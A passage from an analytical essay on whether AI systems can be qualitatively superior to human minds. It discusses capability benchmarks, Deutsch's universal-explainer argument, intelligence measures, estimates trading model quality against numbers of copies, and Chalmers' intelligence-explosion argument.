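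Tests with a wider range of difficulty suggest that the gap between the models is often smaller. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". If every hard challenge were equally difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would solve 43 percent of them given three tries at each, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 39 percent. The GSM-Plus results give reason to doubt that assumption.

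Qualitative superiority, as defined here, also requires a comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra can be qualitatively better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this task without doing anything people could not, since skilled human teams break into well-defended networks too. The simulation also had no security staff trying to stop the attack. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

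### Judging which research is worthwhile

GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed the network test every time, did worse than guessing on TASTE, a test of judgement that measures how often a model picks the AI safety research proposal from a pair that experienced researchers prefer. To get reliable labels, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had the researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about. The paper estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the final labels on 77 percent of the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60 percent.

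The test has only 92 pairs, so someone tossing a coin would score 60 percent or better about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that judgement got worse, but it gives no sign that judgement improved as the models became much better at mathematics and hacking. Many copies of any one of these models voting together would probably not score much higher, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

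TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may themselves be wrong about which proposals would work. *TastyBench* tried to avoid this by asking models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but the test's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that chose their own directions beat ideas from experienced people, but on problems where the agents could try a method and measure the result, so they had less need of good judgement beforehand.

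Axiom's experience also suggests that models can acquire a kind of taste when feedback is quick. One of its Lean experts first had to teach the agents which ways of writing mathematics were good, but the company says they later learned this on their own.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests judgement on a much larger scale. Six language models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The study compared these with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. As a group, the proposals covered the tasks and general methods in those papers, but they rarely included the concrete approaches the researchers chose.

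In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The AI proposals came closest to the real papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. These ratings are averages, so a few of the 90,000 proposals may have been brilliant. At ten minutes per proposal, an expert would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years, to review them all.

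## What qualitative superiority means and whether there is room for it

When an AI system solves a long-standing problem, it may have done something people could not do, or just something nobody had spent enough time on. Only the first would be qualitative superiority. To tell them apart, we have to decide how capable the human-level minds in the comparison are, and how much time and help they get.

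Suppose the standard is a million AI copies, each as good as a top mathematician, working for a hundred years. A system has qualitative superiority on a problem if it can solve the problem and those 100 million researcher-years would almost certainly fail. More problems would qualify if we allowed fewer copies or less time. The classification can therefore change over time, because cheaper chips let developers run more copies, which will be enough to solve some problems that once needed a better mind.

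More copies clearly cannot make up for some missing abilities. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a simple predictor called Laplace's rule of succession. After a coin has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times, the rule gives the next flip a chance of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. The rule can learn any bias, but if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, it will go on predicting about 50 percent forever. A person would spot the pattern within a dozen flips. A million copies of the rule, each running a million times faster, would still predict 50 percent.

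### A person with paper and endless time

People may not be limited in the way Laplace's rule is, because they can follow instructions for using a different method. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. With the right table and enough tape, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following the table. If thinking is a kind of computation, this person could work through every thought of a supposedly superior mind one step at a time, and the superior mind's only advantage would be speed.

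The physicist David Deutsch builds a more ambitious argument on this idea. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) rejects the worry that AI might one day think so well that people would be like insects to it. He argues that human brains can think anything an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both.

When Patel asked about this in the *David Deutsch* episode of his podcast, Deutsch divided the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he said that even if another mind had a circuit that people lack, the circuit could only exchange signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so engineers could in principle add one to a human brain.

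The question about software is whether some concepts are permanently beyond people. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that they might be, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper already do. If Rees means that they lack anything else, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. In his view, people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can.

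This is stronger than the argument about pencil and paper, because it concerns understanding as well as calculation. Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean only the creation of explanations, and he believes every thinker must create them in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. If he is right, a superior AI could make better guesses sooner, but it could not have a kind of thought that we are incapable of.

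### Following steps and finding them

A machine that is "only faster" than people can be faster by a very large factor. A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce one token. A million people who divided the arithmetic perfectly would need more than three weeks per token, and more than 600 years for a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long.

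They would also need the model's parameters. Finding these by doing a training run of 10^26 operations by hand would take them about 30 trillion years. The pencil-and-paper argument assumes that the person already has the superior mind's program, whereas a human-level mind that runs faster is still running its own program.

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit what people can do. He told Patel that many versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. His remedy is to give people the same hardware as the AI. But a person with enough extra hardware to match a superior AI would no longer be a human-level mind. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually close any gap by enhancing themselves, but until they did, the AI could still do work that they could not.

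His view of apes also suggests that universal hardware is not enough. He guesses that someone could in principle install a human intellect in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's brain could run a mind that does algebra, yet no ape does algebra. The important difference would then be in the program, and the argument depends on no program surpassing ours as far as ours surpasses the ape's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes him calling it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. One participant in the discussion points out that people can't easily check whether they are universal, because they can't think of the ideas that are beyond them.

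Something could be beyond human understanding without being supernatural. Its explanation could take longer than a lifetime to learn, or require someone to keep more ideas in mind at once than people can. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who try to learn linear algebra and fail. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann with a pencil and an endless paper tape. The person would still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

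Deutsch would probably reply that the person could learn it. When Patel asked him about the roughly one in five American adults who cannot add up a bank deposit slip, Deutsch said that, except in cases of brain damage, culture and lack of interest hold them back, rather than hardware. Patel found this hard to reconcile with the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually learn, the definition of qualitative superiority also depends on how long they would take.

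Following steps and finding them are different abilities. Vinge's dog, which has a thousand years to think, can neither find a proof nor read instructions for writing one. Deutsch could accept this, because he thinks people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

A beginner can follow a procedure for playing chess without being able to come up with it. Turing designed a chess program in 1948, before any computer could run it, and worked through its rules on paper. Given enough time for each move, a beginner could beat a grandmaster by following the printed rules of a modern program by hand. But the beginner couldn't explain the moves and would lose without the rules.

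A player could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best. A beginner could understand this rule but never finish applying it. Strong players succeed because they ignore almost all continuations. Suppose there are 30 legal moves in each position, and a strong player can tell that only three are worth considering. Looking ten moves ahead for each side then means examining 3^20 lines of play, or about 3.5 billion. A player who can't rule out any moves has to examine 30^20, which is 10^20 times as many. No developer could run enough extra copies to make up for that. Deutsch himself says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's has come from confining the search to more promising branches.

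Someone who checks a proof has a different kind of advantage, because they can recognise a good answer once they have it. Multiplying two 300-digit prime numbers takes about 90,000 small multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand in a few weeks. Recovering the primes from their product is so much harder that much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty. Similarly, a mathematician may be able to confirm that every step of a proof is valid without being able to find those steps among all the other valid ones. Hutter remarks that a program that produces one true statement after another, without distinguishing the ones that matter, is not very intelligent.

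### How close people are to the ceiling

Even if better minds are possible, people might already be so close to the best possible one that there is little room for improvement. Hutter uses games to explore this. Tic-tac-toe has a strategy that never loses, and many people know it. In a world of nothing but tic-tac-toe, nobody could behave more intelligently than someone who used that strategy, however fast they thought. Chess also has a best strategy, but no computer can carry it out, so players can keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

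Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that applies the same reasoning to the world at large. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple environments count the most. The weights add up to no more than 1, which means that no agent can score above 1.

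The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. Nobody can build it, because it would have to consider every program that might be generating its surroundings, which no computer can do. But real agents can approach its score, as chess players approach perfect play.

The existence of a maximum does not show that people are near it. Hutter doubts that they are, though he can't rule it out, and he sees no good reason to think people are close to the top even among possible biological minds. He also points out that if people were near the maximum, they should be able to record a society of superior machines, play the recording in slow motion and understand what was going on.

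A small gap below the maximum could still matter a great deal. Whether a gap looks small depends partly on the scale. If we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the scale no longer has a maximum. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but he suggests that among very capable agents, a tiny difference in score might decide which survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race.

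Vinding (2020) uses chess ratings in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* to argue that there is less room above the best people than many assume. A beginner may have a rating of around 300, Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3,600. The best human is more than 2,500 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play. Yet under the rating formula, a player who is 700 points behind should score less than 2 percent, so a perfect player would beat Carlsen nearly every time. The estimate of perfect play is also uncertain, because the best chess programs already have ratings of around 3,600 on lists that compare programs with one another.

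Reaching the top of the range might take a very large amount of computing power. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He takes this as a reason to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively. But how modest a linear gain is depends on how performance is measured. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

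Geniuses don't show us the upper limit of intelligence either. MIRI gives a genetic reason. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Complicated abilities therefore tend to be shared by nearly everybody, and even Einstein's brain was a slightly different version of the usual design. Likewise, the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what a primate could achieve.

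### Humans and chimpanzees

People appear to be clearly qualitatively superior to chimpanzees, since no number of chimpanzees, however long they had, would land on the Moon. But no person could do that alone either. As Yudkowsky points out, people have brains about four times as large as chimpanzees do, and they are also more numerous and much better at communicating. The more of the Moon landing we attribute to writing and large populations, the less we can attribute to better brains.

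Many researchers attribute human intelligence mostly to culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over many generations rather than from innate brainpower. Several people often invent the same thing independently, as with the telephone, which suggests that the ingredients for the invention were already in circulation. They also cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname were more inventive in more diverse counties. On their account, human ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years mainly because larger brains were better at learning from and teaching others.

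Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from how little early people invented. For hundreds of thousands of years, progress was so slow that a typical generation gained nothing from it. Natural selection could hardly have favoured inventiveness if almost nobody benefited, so he thinks it favoured the ability to preserve what others already knew.

The history of our species is good evidence for the importance of culture. Vinding notes that early humans presumably had roughly our potential to learn science and mathematics, but had nobody to teach them. Most of the visible difference between their lives and ours arose without any great change in the brain.

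But only some brains can make use of a culture. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them more than a hundred signs, yet none has learned algebra. Yudkowsky expects that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If people need both the brain and the culture to learn such things, we can't say how much each contributes, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

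Yudkowsky also draws evidence from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, improvements in the brain's design would have let our ancestors do the same thinking with smaller brains. Their brains grew instead. This also fits the cultural account, since a larger brain may have been useful for learning more, but it still suggests that the benefits of extra thinking did not fall off sharply on the way to human intelligence. They may have fallen off since, as Neanderthals possibly had larger brains than we do.

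Perhaps the biggest gains can happen only once. Vinding describes language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one. People already have a physics that predicts very accurately how the planets move, so a superior mind could refine it but could not repeat the step from having no physics to having one. He therefore thinks it is misleading to expect AI to surpass people the way people surpassed chimpanzees.

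Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but suspects that others remain. People still share what they know slowly, through speech and writing, and each child has to learn it from scratch. Humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the communication threshold, while minds that could transfer complete skills to one another would be much further along. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, if we had already crossed the decisive threshold.

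Vinding also believes that people could understand a superior mind far better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory would apply to it too. That may well be true, but understanding what limits a mind is much easier than doing its work. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can explain what a grandmaster is trying to achieve, but most people who know the rules couldn't find the grandmaster's next move.

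The comparison with chimpanzees can't show how much a better brain would add to an existing culture, because brains and culture developed together. AI developers can study the two separately by training two models of different designs on the same text, so that both start with the same written culture, and measuring how much their abilities differ.

### How to recognise a better mind

Evidence that a system is qualitatively superior in a field has to rule out that it merely did more thinking. The most direct test is to record how much thinking the system did, let human-level minds do far more, and see whether they catch up.

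Suppose a new system solves 60 percent of a set of problems. A team of human-level copies solves 20 percent, then 30 percent with ten times as much thinking, and 40 percent with a hundred times as much. If that trend continued, the team would match the system with ten thousand times as much thinking. The system would then save a great deal of effort, but it would have qualitative superiority only if that much extra thinking were impractical. If the team instead solved 20, 24 and 25 percent, its results would be levelling off far below 60 percent, and probably no practical amount of help would close the gap.

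The test also has to separate ability from knowledge. MIRI suggests that one sign of a large gap is a solution that others wouldn't recognise as a solution if it were described to them in advance. Nobody in 1517 could have told from the design of an air conditioner that it would cool a house, because nobody knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But people in 1517 had brains like ours, and a good teacher could have explained it to them. So a solution may baffle people only because its author knows more than they do.

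Teaching could help to show whether experts lack an idea or an ability. They could study the system's explanation and then try new problems of the same kind. If they succeeded, they had lacked an idea, and the system's advantage lay in finding it. If they still failed after years of study, they probably lacked the ability. They might also learn to check the system's answers without learning to produce any, as with the two primes.

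Go provides unusually strong evidence that there is room for qualitative superiority. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days and nearly five million games against itself, surpassed what people had learned about the game. Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem is weaker evidence, because the published proof does not show how many copies worked on it.

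### One field or all of them

A system can be far better than people in one field and useless in every other. Hutter mentions Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. This kind of specialisation adds little to a system's score on the Legg–Hutter measure. If the shortest program that describes an environment is 1,000 bits long, a perfect result there adds at most 2^(−1,000) to the score.

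The coin-flipping example shows why the best specialist may be less general than its rivals. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, nothing can beat a program that always predicts 73 percent. Laplace's rule comes close after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is less precise than either but can also notice when a coin's flips alternate. Someone who tested all three only on the 73 percent coin would conclude that the simplest program was the most intelligent.

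It's not obvious what superiority in all fields would mean. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI replied that some problems occur more often than others in the real world. A coin that has landed heads a million times in a row will probably land heads again, and a mind that exploits regularities like this can do well almost anywhere. A more useful standard would therefore be superiority in every kind of intellectual work people do, rather than in every conceivable problem.

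A system could fall well short of that standard and still surpass people in many fields. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over a well-defended computer network in every run but did worse than guessing at judging research proposals. Thorstad makes a related point about people in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a small difference between Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Likewise, a system might be better at mathematics than every mathematician but only ordinary at designing AI. A company could still use it for mathematics but would need people or human-level copies for the design work.

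## How many copies an improvement in quality is worth

A developer can use each improvement in its software partly to run more copies and partly to build a better mind, so it rarely has to commit to only one. To choose the mix, it needs to know roughly how many extra copies would help as much as a given gain in ability.

### Spending a gain in software

Suppose a new training method reaches any level of ability with a tenth of the computing power, so effective compute rises tenfold. The developer could use as much training compute as before and get a model that would have needed ten times as much under the old method. Or it could train a model with the same ability as before that takes less compute to run. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency would let a developer run two to four times as many copies at the same ability. The low figure applies if the method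 reduces the model's size and its training text equally, and the high figure if it reduces only the size. By the same reasoning, a tenfold gain would allow about 3 to 10 times as many copies.

In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a company has used 10^26 operations to train a model and 10^26 to run it, and has another 10^26 available. It could double its output by running twice as many copies. It could also double the training compute, and the better model might produce twice the output with the original running compute. In that case, the improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of copies. Training compute can replace running compute this way only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and beyond that each further exchange gains less.

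Developers can take the compute needed to run a model into account when choosing its size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) looks for the best use of a compute budget that covers both training and repeated tries at each problem. It recommends training smaller models on much more text than rules that count only training compute would. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that actual models are shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size those rules recommend.

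GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that longer reasoning reduces the number of copies that can run, because each copy needs more computing power. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Greenblatt's guess

Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute could give a developer 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able within its profession. On the bell curve he assumes, someone one standard deviation above average is better than 84 percent of the profession.

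He expects about six such gains in the first year after AI takes over all of a company's AI research. The table starts from his 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed.

| | At the start | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | About 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | About 200 times |
| Ability in AI research | 0.5 standard deviations below the best person | 6.7 above |
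| Ability in similar fields | 1 standard deviation below the best person | 6.2 above |

His factors multiply to about 15 million copies running at 190 times human speed, and he rounds these figures up. With the rounded figures, the copies would do as much thinking as 4 billion people, not counting their greater ability.

Greenblatt puts only part of the gain into ability because some work divides easily among many workers and benefits less from intelligence. A developer that wants to train several generations of models in a year also has to keep each training run short, which favours smaller and faster models.

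He acknowledges that the mix is speculative, and it may be too generous. Part of his evidence on ability comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token at release. Better software can raise ability without making the model larger, which keeps the number of copies from falling. To triple that number as well, the developer would also have to reduce the computing power each copy needs.

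### Ranks and standard deviations

Greenblatt also gives a version based on rank, in which each tenfold gain improves a copy's rank 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. To extend the scale beyond first place, he imagines choosing the best person from several Earths. Six tenfold gains improve a copy's rank by a factor of 20^6, or 64 million, so a copy that began as the 100th best in its field would match the best person from about 640,000 Earths.

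The two versions roughly agree about people who are good at their jobs but not outstanding. Someone who moves from 1.5 to 2.7 standard deviations above the median goes from the top 7 percent to the top 0.35 percent, about a 19-fold improvement in rank. The same gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves rank about 1,000-fold for someone who starts at 5, because people become rarer and rarer towards the end of a bell curve.

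| Standard deviations above the median | Standing in a profession of 2 million |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Best on 2 Earths |
| 6 | Best on 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best on 400,000 Earths |
| 11 | Best on about 3 × 10^21 Earths |

After six tenfold gains, the copies are about 7 standard deviations above the median in the rank version and about 11 in the standard-deviation version. If *x* is the number of tenfold gains and *a* is a constant, the share of people who are better than the AI falls as 10^(−*ax*) in the rank version and roughly as 10^(−(*ax*)²) in the standard-deviation version.

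Greenblatt prefers standard deviations to ranks for ability beyond the human range, mainly because of Go. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 operations would be three to eight tenfold gains past the point where programs overtook the best player. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, but the rank version implies that after three gains it would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths. Near the top of the human range, he thinks ranks may work better, because standard deviations predict faster progress there than AI has made.

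Neither version makes literal sense at 11 standard deviations. Greenblatt guesses that human variation stops at around 7 to 9, because there are limits to what a human brain can be. If so, searching any number of Earths would not turn up such a person. This doesn't settle whether a large team of ordinary experts could do the same work. Both scales measure how rare an ability is among people, and a rare ability is not always very productive. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve far more than the median researcher, so Greenblatt expects further gains in ability to remain valuable for a while. In other fields, someone 6 standard deviations better than the best person might do only slightly better work.

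### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, an American college entrance test, 1.2 higher on the law school entrance test and 1.9 higher on advanced school calculus. He puts the typical gain at about 1 standard deviation, and estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. But these gains are measured against the spread among exam takers rather than among people in a profession, and a model with a high score on the law school test may still be a poor lawyer.

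OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3, in competitive programming and school mathematics. Each step used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Total training compute rose by much less than tenfold because, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reinforcement learning was then a small part of it.

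AlphaGo Zero suggests a higher figure. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to somewhat better than the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, which would be about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. However, progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and a larger version of the program seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels.

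Greenblatt gets the highest figure from human brains. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12 percent, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12 percent, which would add 6 standard deviations of IQ. If only half of each tenfold increase in compute goes into a larger model and the rest into more training data, the figure falls to 3. He gives this comparison little weight. Good health and good genes may improve both brain size and test scores, and nobody has a brain near ten times the normal size.

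These estimates range from about 0.7 to 6 standard deviations per gain. At 0.7, six gains would add 4.2 standard deviations and leave the copies 3 to 4 standard deviations above the best person. At 4, six gains would add 24 standard deviations, and comparisons with people would have little meaning.

Greenblatt checks his answer by counting years of progress instead of compute. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers, a gap of about 3 standard deviations. Five more years at the same rate would add 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from the compute method. But if AI was already speeding up the research, and those gains would normally have taken three years, the result is only 5.

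### Turning ability into copies

Davidson and Houlden measure ability by its effect on the pace of research, because standard deviations don't give a number of copies. If an improvement speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. Improvements in ability, speed and running cost can therefore be added together.

They then ask how many doublings of copies a doubling of training efficiency is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Half a doubling in each figure comes from the model being cheaper to run than an equally able model trained by the old method. The remaining 1.2 or 2 comes from producing more with the same running compute. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2, giving more weight to the experiments. Since they think training efficiency has recently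 doubled about every six months, software by their measure doubles every three. (The conversion also doubles their initial estimate of the returns to software research.)

At a rate of 2, doubling training efficiency is worth as much as having four times as many copies. A tenfold gain is worth 100 times as many, compared with about 50 at the lower rate and 316 at the higher. Without the conversion, a tenfold gain would count as only 3 to 10 times as many copies, which is how many the developer could run at the old ability. Most of the estimated value of better training therefore comes from greater ability, which is also the hardest part to measure.

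The differences grow as the gains accumulate. Six tenfold gains are worth about 16 billion times as many copies at a rate of 1.7, a trillion times as many at 2, and a thousand trillion times as many at 2.5. No developer could run that many copies, and a trillionfold increase in human-level researchers might achieve very little more than a millionfold increase would.

The calculation can survive this objection because it uses copies only as a unit for measuring improvements in quality. With Davidson and Houlden's usual exponents, 100 times as many copies make research about 4 times faster. The calculation depends on each tenfold gain in effective compute continuing to make research about 4 times faster, which could happen even if huge numbers of literal copies were useless. But the evidence for the conversion comes from small models and from differences among people, so it can't show that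 a gain far above the human range would help as much as one within it.

One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that its model is far more detailed than our knowledge of its inputs justifies. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate the inputs from several angles. There are only two angles for the value of ability, and by the sixth gain the two estimates differ by a factor of about 60,000.

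### Trading training for thinking

Experiments can estimate more directly how many copies an improvement in quality is worth. Researchers can measure how much extra inference compute a model with less training needs to match a better one. The extra compute may go to more tries, longer reasoning or a wider search, so the result is an amount of inference compute rather than strictly a number of copies.

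An early measurement, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let the program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until it was examining as few positions as it could.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated the Hex experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference* and found that the exchange rate between search and training changed with the level of play. For weak programs, about 40 times as much search replaced a tenfold increase in training. Near perfect play, a program needed about 40 times as much training to replace a 13-fold increase in search. At perfect play, neither could replace the other, because a program needed a minimum amount of both.

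For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. When a computer could easily check the answers, as with programs and formal proofs, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute might replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Without an easy check, repeated tries could replace only about a tenfold increase. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, but he bases it on these two studies, so it isn't independent evidence.

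Newer models show a similar pattern. On a set of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that the best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 percent, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The post calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a 14-fold difference is closer to 1.2. If the less-trained models were also smaller, each token took less compute, and the difference in inference compute was less than 14-fold. In every period the study covered, scores stopped improving after some number of tokens, and models with more training reached higher scores.

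These rates of roughly 10 to 100 are at or below Davidson and Houlden's range of 50 to 316. The comparison is loose because the rates concern test scores, while Davidson and Houlden's range concerns the pace of research.

The type of training matters too. Ord estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the evidence weak because Ord read the rates from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better method of reinforcement learning more than doubled the improvement from each increase in compute.

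### Tasks beyond any number of copies

The number of weaker copies needed to match a better model can vary enormously between tasks, even when the two models stay the same. If the better model solves a problem half the time and a perfect checker can recognise the solution, matching it takes about 7 copies that each have a 10 percent chance of success, 69 with a 1 percent chance, or 693,000 with a one-in-a-million chance, and no number is enough if the copies have no chance.

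Tests of AI models show some of this variation. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from about ten times as much basic training. They gained almost nothing on roughly 10 percent of the tests the paper examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken.

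Harder tasks generally favour a better model over more copies. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several answers. In this model, extra tries are a better use of compute than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. For language models, according to *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), results in which extra inference replaces training depend on the smaller model already having a useful rate of success. Epoch AI says that more reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute.

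A single rate for all tasks therefore can't exist if even one useful task can't be done by any number of copies. A whole field can still have a rate, because researchers who can't solve one problem can often work on another or find a way around it. Davidson and Houlden's definition allows for this because it is based on how fast the field advances, whichever problems it solves. Their rate could still change as research continues. A better mind will become worth more and more copies if the copies use up the problems they can solve, and fewer if extra ability soon stops helping.

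It is also easier to get more copies from a better mind than to get a better mind from more copies. Running costs keep falling. At the faster end of Epoch AI's estimates, a job that only the newest model can do, and that costs $50,000, would cost $500 two years later, so the developer could run 100 times as many copies for the same money. A developer that has only more copies gets a better mind if those copies work out how to train one.

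## Which kind of superiority the intelligence explosion needs

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to begin when a machine became clever enough to design a better one. A company could also start a runaway process if it used AI systems as researchers and they kept finding cheaper ways to run more of them. This second process doesn't require a machine cleverer than a person, but it rests on demanding assumptions of its own.

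### Each mind designs a better one

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the better-mind argument premise by premise. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
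2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. "Soon after" can mean decades, and each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a ban on research might. He assumes that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, so running a mind faster is not enough to move from one step to the next. He mentions growth in the number of minds only in a footnote, as a "population explosion" of artificial researchers that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had discussed in 1985.

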